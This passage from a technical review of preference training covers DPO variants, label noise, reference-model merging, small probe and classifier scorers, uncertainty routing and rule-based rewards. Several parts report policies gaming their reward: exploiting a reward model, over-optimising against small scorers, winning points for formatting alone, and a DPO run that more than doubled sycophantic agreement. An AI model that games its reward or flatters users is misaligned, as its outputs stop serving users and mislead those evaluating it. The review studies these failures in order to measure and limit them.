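DP3O recovered about half of the advantage of iterative training with 42% less training time. The other half probably comes from fresh responses. This fits Meta's results, in which offline DPO fell behind even with a reward model's labels. A developer who can't afford to generate new responses can still get some of the gain by training a preference model first.

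Iterative DPO did worst with very noisy labels because it treats each of its preference model's choices as certain. When that model is barely better than chance at picking the better response, every round trains the policy on near-random pairs. If $\alpha$ is low, DP3O's targets move towards 50% in that case, and the policy changes less.

These tests favour a separate preference model in one respect, because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The gains were smaller with larger models and GPT-4's labels. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O's length-adjusted win rate was 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them.

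### Errors that build up across rounds

Even a modest share of wrong labels can make later rounds harmful. Iterative DPO often uses each round's policy as the reference model for the next. If that policy has learned a mistake, the next round no longer discourages it, because the reference model now makes the same mistake.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested this with a 3B Llama model. A 13B reward model labelled the policy's responses in each round, and Fu and Xue swapped a fixed share of the labels. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the policies with the fine-tuned starting model.

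| Method | Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| TPMM-DPO | None | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| TPMM-DPO | 10% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Iterative DPO kept improving with accurate labels, but when 10% of the labels were wrong, its performance peaked in the second round. In the third round, its win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

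TPMM-DPO builds a steadier reference model by averaging the weights of the policies from all the rounds so far:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t} a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t a_t = 1.$$

The method learns only the shares $a_t$, setting them so that the merged model favors the chosen responses. An extra term keeps the shares from all going to one policy. This adds little computation, but the developer has to store every earlier policy. A plain average of the weights reached 63.7% in the third round with noisy labels, so most of the method's improvement over plain averaging came from learning the shares.

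Merging can't make up for very poor labels. With half of them swapped, TPMM-DPO ended at 50.1%, no better than the starting model. A DPO loss that corrects for a known rate of wrong labels also did well in the 10% test, reaching 65.9% without a merged reference model. It is simpler, so developers could try it first.

Updating the reference model helped in the Meta maths runs but hurt here. This is probably because a program checking maths answers makes few mistakes, so the updated reference model had fewer errors to preserve.

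### What do current recipes use?

Recent open recipes use both online and offline training, and the choice depends largely on the resources needed to generate a new response. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes eight stages that turn a 106-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. The last stage, for general conversation, trains the policy online using GRPO and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The researchers preferred this to DPO because the reward then applies to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset.

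The researchers did not have to train the reward model, and it is small beside the policy, so the usual objections to a separate scorer were weak. They were more worried about reward hacking. They therefore trained first on tasks with reliable rewards, such as maths and code that a program can check, and put the preference stage last so that the policy had less time to exploit the reward model. They also penalised overlong responses as further protection.

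Choosing the prompts turned out to be difficult. Chang and colleagues tried three public preference datasets as sources.

- Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF noticeably damaged coding and instruction following.
- HelpSteer3's more complex prompts were hard for the reward model to score, and scientific reasoning got worse.
- Prompts about detailed instructions or tool use were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't tell whether a response met all the requirements.

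The online training stage used 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, after examples with empty or broken responses were removed. It raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other monitored benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. There was no DPO run for comparison, so the results show that online training worked but not that DPO would have done worse.

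Fresh responses are far more expensive for a research agent, which may search the web a dozen times before it answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this at Tencent before choosing DPO for their 8B agent. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the provider's rate limits.

For DPO, Zhou and colleagues had their fine-tuned agent attempt each task several times, and an LLM judge scored the attempts. Pairing each of the two best with each of the two worst gave four pairs per task, or about 21,000 in total. They put the search cost of DPO training at zero, but collecting the attempts took searches too. By their own assumptions of 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches, 21,000 pairs imply at least 21,000 attempts and about $315, which is close to the price of the short GRPO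 run. The saving comes from reusing the pairs, since every new online run requires new paid searches. They estimate that the full online training of two competing agents cost more than $2,900 for one and $4,300 for the other.

DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The next table compares the agent's results on a Chinese test of hard web searches with those of agents trained online.

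| Agent | After fine-tuning | After preference or online training |
|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, DPO | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| DeepDive-9B, online | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online | – | 31.8 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online | 28.3 | 44.1 |

Online training added almost 16 points for one agent and nothing for another, so its benefit is much less predictable than its cost. WebExplorer and OffSeeker each won three of the six benchmarks. The agents also differ in fine-tuning data, so we can't isolate the effect of training offline from their scores.

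The Allen Institute for AI uses DPO to prepare models for online training. Its OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models all go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent gains from the reinforcement learning stage. In *Olmo 3* (2025), more fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made the 7B reasoning model worse on every test, while DPO on the same data improved it. The version trained with DPO also did better overall after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning than the version that skipped it.

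Half of the pairs in one Olmo 3 dataset needed no scorer. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 32B Qwen model wrote the chosen responses for 125,000 pairs and a 0.6B Qwen model wrote the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT judge helped produce the other 125,000 pairs.

The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning didn't reverse the increase. Training only on the pairs labelled by model size raised the rate more than training only on the judged pairs.

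## Can the reward signal be kept and made cheaper?

Developers can also reduce computation by scoring new responses with a much smaller model. In one recent experiment, a small scorer took less than a tenth as long as a larger judge. In another, replacing the judge reduced the GPU time for the whole training run by 80%. The resulting policies were about as good on the main tests, but the tasks were narrow and the runs fairly short. It is still unclear whether a small scorer can guide long training on open-ended conversation.

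### Probes

A probe avoids the slowest part of using an LLM judge, which is writing out the verdict. The developer freezes a small language model and gives it the user's prompt, the policy's response and one criterion from a rubric, followed by the question of whether the response meets that criterion. The model never answers. Instead, the system takes the hidden state at the last token, which is the vector of numbers that one of the model's layers has computed there, and feeds it to a linear classifier:

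$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the estimated probability that the response meets the criterion. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, together about 2,000 numbers for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. An ordinary reward model also turns a hidden state into a score, but its developers usually train the whole language model too.

The system then takes a weighted average of the results, as with other rubric rewards. Because the probabilities vary continuously, a probe rarely produces the exact ties that weaken GRPO.

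*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) compared probes with two other ways of getting a verdict from Qwen3 models. GPT-4o had labelled whether each of 600 answers to science questions met each criterion. The table shows each method's agreement with those labels, measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

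| Model | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

About a third of the 1.7B model's written verdicts wrongly marked a criterion as met. In one example, the answer to a question about how stars release energy mentioned only that fusion turns hydrogen into helium. The criterion also required an explanation that mass becomes energy. The written verdict accepted the answer, but the probe rejected it.

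Some of the probe's advantage comes from training, because the other two methods in the table used no labels. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model to write GPT-4o's verdicts raised its score from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe's. But on a second dataset, where every rubric had the same six-part format, the fine-tuned model reached 90.2% weighted accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the probe. Fine-tuning a small judge may therefore work just as well when the rubrics are uniform.

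### Training a policy against a probe

The researchers then used several of these scorers to train the same 4B policy with GRPO on 1,600 science questions. GPT-4o graded the policies' answers to 100 other questions.

| Scorer during training | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
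| 8B judge, written verdicts | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe took 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 for the 8B judge. Many judgements ran in parallel and the rest of the training took just as long with either model, so the elapsed time fell by only 21%, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes. GPT-4o's labels for training the probe cost $2.43.

The result shows that the probe was about as useful as this particular judge, but not that it was better. The researchers ran each set-up only once, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap (0.573–0.708 for the probe and 0.523–0.662 for the judge). GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and also graded the policies, which favours the probe. The 8B judge had no fine-tuning and was prompted to answer with only a 0 or 1. A judge that reasoned first might have done better, and so might the same 8B model if its probability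 of "Yes" had been used as the reward.

Human raters on the research team compared the probe-trained policy with the starting policy without knowing which was which. They preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 of 100 cases and the starting policy in six. They didn't compare the two trained policies with each other.

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on existing answers but trained the worst policy. In eight groups of four responses sampled late in training, it gave every response a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so a difference of 0.0005 affected the policy as much as a difference of about 0.1 did under the 8B judge. Much of the training signal was probably noise. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that a scorer must both rank existing responses correctly and separate the policy's own.

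The 1.7B probe also gave high scores. Its average reward in those groups was 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.643 on the test questions. For the 8B judge, the figures were 0.706 and 0.594. The questions differed, and eight groups are a small sample, but early over-optimisation would produce a gap like the probe's. The comparison uses one checkpoint, after 800 steps, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's scores were still rising.

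### Distilling a large judge

A developer who already uses a large judge can train small models to reproduce its verdicts. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) did this for a 7B policy that checks a claim by breaking it into questions, answering them from a document and deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. A 32B Qwen judge scored several parts of the reward, such as whether the document could answer each question.

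The researchers replaced the judge with eight classifiers, one for each kind of judgement, and trained them on the 32B judge's saved verdicts. Each classifier is a LoRA adapter on ModernBERT-large, a model with about 400 million parameters that processes a text in one pass without generating a reply.

| | 32B judge | Small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs (H100) | 2 | 1 |
| Elapsed time | 120 h | 48 h |
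| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Accuracy on nine benchmarks related to the training data | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on CoverBench, unrelated | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, unrelated | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours, but the developer only has to train them once. The saving also depends on whether the judge's verdicts already exist. If they don't, the developer could collect them during a first run with the 32B judge, assuming that run produces enough.

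| Number of runs | 32B judge throughout | Classifiers, verdicts already saved | Classifiers after a first run with the 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 GPU-hours | 24 + 48 = 72 | No saving |
| 2 | 480 | 24 + 96 = 120 | 240 + 24 + 48 = 312 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 24 + 480 = 504 | 240 + 24 + 432 = 696 |

Distillation therefore saves 70% on a single run and 79% over ten runs when saved verdicts are available, and 71% over ten runs when they are not.

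The 0.5-point loss is about a fifth of the gain from training with the 32B judge. The untrained policy already scored 83.7% on the nine related benchmarks, and training added 2.6 points with the judge and 2.1 with the classifiers. On the two unrelated benchmarks, the untrained policy averaged 68.5% when prompted to reason step by step. Training raised this to 69.8% with the judge but only to 68.7% with the classifiers. These differences could partly be noise, since they come from single runs.

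The reward also included a direct check of the policy's final verdict against the correct one, which probably limited the harm from the classifiers' mistakes. A task without known answers wouldn't have this protection.

### Tiny reward models and adapters

Small models can also learn from preference pairs instead of a particular judge's verdicts. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained ModernBERT models to compare two responses by filling in a blank with the number of the better one. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

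| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists, one per subject | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| One 400M model for all three subjects | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| 70B reward model | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

The specialists nearly matched the 70B model on reasoning and safety but trailed it by 11 points on chat. Fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations beforehand narrowed that gap to about six points. The weakness in chat matters because conversation usually needs a learned scorer, while programs can already check many maths and coding answers. Pan suggests that the cause was a shortage of good conversational preference data, which may be easier to fix than a lack of capacity in the small models.

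The specialists process both responses together, while the 70B model scores them separately, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable. Processing pairs also reduces the saving in computation, because comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight means processing 56 responses instead of eight. The 400M model is 175 times smaller than the 70B model but would then need only about 25 times less computation. Pan didn't train a policy against any of these models.

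Another compromise is to freeze a larger judge and train a small adapter for it. *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges* (Agnihotri and Pandey, 2025) gives a frozen 7B model a one-line rubric and trains a LoRA adapter with 0.8% as many parameters. By the memory estimates used earlier, training the adapter's roughly 56 million parameters takes about 0.9 GB, compared with 112 GB for the full model. Running the judge still requires the 14 GB of frozen weights.

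The judge scored 96.2% on RewardBench, higher than specialised reward models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. A 7B policy trained against it with PPO reached 92% on GSM8K, while a 70B DPO baseline scored 61.8%. This is weak evidence that training against such a judge beats DPO, since the two policies differed in more than their training method. A program could also have checked the GSM8K answers. The RewardBench score is encouraging, but Malik and colleagues found that such scores are often poor predictors of how well a policy will do after PPO.

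### Sending only doubtful cases to a strong judge

A cheap judge can be nearly as accurate as an expensive one on average and still do badly on difficult cases. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging computer-use agents, found that a 42-fold cut in price lowered overall accuracy by only about three points. On the hard cases, however, Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $100 for the full benchmark, was right 69.7% of the time, while the best judge costing under $3 was right 57.0% of the time.

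Uncertainty routing uses a cheap scorer for most comparisons and a strong judge for the rest. Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of reward models and reasoning judges appeared earlier, trained an 8B reward model to compare two responses and estimate how familiar the pair is. It computes

$$d = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $g$ is the raw difference in reward and $\phi$ is a vector calculated from the model's hidden state for the pair. The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises which regions the training data covered, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The uncertainty $u$ is close to 1 for a familiar pair and larger for an unusual one. Dividing by $u$ makes the reward model less confident about unusual pairs.

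A familiar pair can still be a close call if people disagree about it. A stronger judge can't settle a question on which people's preferences really differ, so the system ignores this kind of doubt when deciding what to send. The procedure for each prompt is as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses, and the reward model compares every pair.
2. If a pair's uncertainty is at or below a chosen threshold, the system keeps the reward model's estimate $d$.
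3. Otherwise, the strong judge names a winner or a tie. The system converts a win into a large positive difference, a loss into a large negative one and a tie into zero.
4. Each response's advantage is the average of its differences from the others.

Suppose the policy writes four responses, the threshold is 1.3, and the system treats the judge's choice of winner as 95% certain, which gives a difference of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94. The table shows the comparisons for response A.

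| A compared with | Reward model's difference | Uncertainty | Difference used |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.6 | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| C | +0.3 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| D | +0.9 | 1.5 | −2.94 (the judge prefers D) |

A's advantage would be +0.6 with the reward model alone, but it is −0.68 with routing, so the judge's single verdict makes training discourage A instead of reinforcing it.

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong judge and tested the system on RM-Bench. For comparison, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

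| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 9 min |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 19 min |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 37 min |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 50 min |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94 min |

Routing 44% of the pairs gained about 70% of the possible improvement in a little over half the time. The effect on trained policies was smaller. The next table shows win rates for an 8B Llama policy after one pass over about 20,000 prompts.

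| Scoring during training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Reward model only | None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random pairs to the judge | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Random pairs to the judge | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

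Sending 18.3% of the pairs to the judge raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.7 points over the reward model alone. But sending a few random pairs lowered it by 1.6 points, even though the judge is more accurate, so differences of this size may be partly noise. No run used the judge for every pair, so it is unclear how much of the judge's full benefit routing preserved.

Routing also can't catch mistakes the reward model makes with high confidence. If the model has learned from many examples to prefer long answers, a padded answer looks familiar, so it isn't sent to the judge. The cost may also rise during training as the policy's responses become less like the reward model's data. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judge's verdicts to that data, which would make similar pairs familiar next time, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

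The same idea works within a single judge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trained a router to choose between a quick verdict and one with written reasoning. On test data similar to its training data, the router matched the accuracy of using written reasoning every time, at about half the cost. Asking a judge whether it is sure would be easier, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that language models' reports of their own uncertainty are unreliable.

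### Rules instead of a learned scorer

A rule-based check is the cheapest scorer where answers can be verified. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) used a typical one to train an 8B model on GSM8K. A response earned 1 point if its final answer matched the reference and another 0.1 if it put its reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

The rule gives the same 1.1 points to a clear solution and to a muddled one that reaches the right number. On difficult problems, it can also reward formatting alone. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and only one uses the tags, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65. A lone correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage if their formatting matched, because GRPO removes the difference in scale between 0.1 and 1.

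Rules can still reduce the work left for a learned scorer. Roy Dipta and colleagues used rules to check the format, the number of questions and the final verdict, and used a judge only for qualities that rules couldn't measure.

### Do small scorers withstand long training?

Earlier experiments suggest caution about small scorers. In tests by Gao and colleagues, policies over-optimised more against smaller reward models, and training was less stable with NVIDIA's 7B reward model than with its 72B one. In the Meta–Yale study, judges that gave scores without reasoning eventually led to worse policies, even at 14B parameters. Probes and small classifiers also score without written reasoning. Adding rubrics to the 14B judge didn't prevent over-optimisation, though checking specific criteria may leave a policy fewer ways to cheat than a single overall score does.

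The probe experiment was too short to be conclusive. Its 800 steps covered 25,600 responses, about 3% of the number in the earlier example training run. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long but incorrect answers. A longer run would give a policy more time to learn to produce such answers.

Small scorers are cheap to replace as the policy changes. The probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the researchers added answers from two other model families to its test. A developer could label 500 of the policy's latest responses and fit a new probe for a few dollars, whereas retraining a large reward model on human labels might cost thousands. Nobody has yet shown that repeated refitting keeps a probe reliable throughout a long training run. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues,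 2026) examines the related question of how long a fine-tuned judge remains useful.

A convincing test would train the same policy for thousands of steps against small and large scorers, repeat each run with several seeds, and have people rate the responses during training. It would also include a DPO policy trained on the same labels. In the probe and DecomposeRL experiments, training with a lightweight scorer improved on the starting policy. Neither included a DPO policy, so they can't show whether online training with a lightweight scorer beats offline training without one.

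Until such a test exists, developers can check a small scorer during training by sending a sample of responses to a stronger judge. In the earlier example, grading 1% of the 819,200 responses with GPT-5 mini would cost about $16 in output tokens. If the small scorer's average reward keeps rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the developer should stop the run. The stronger judge should preferably be a different model from the one that labelled the small scorer's training data, because the small scorer is likely to share the labelling model's mistakes.
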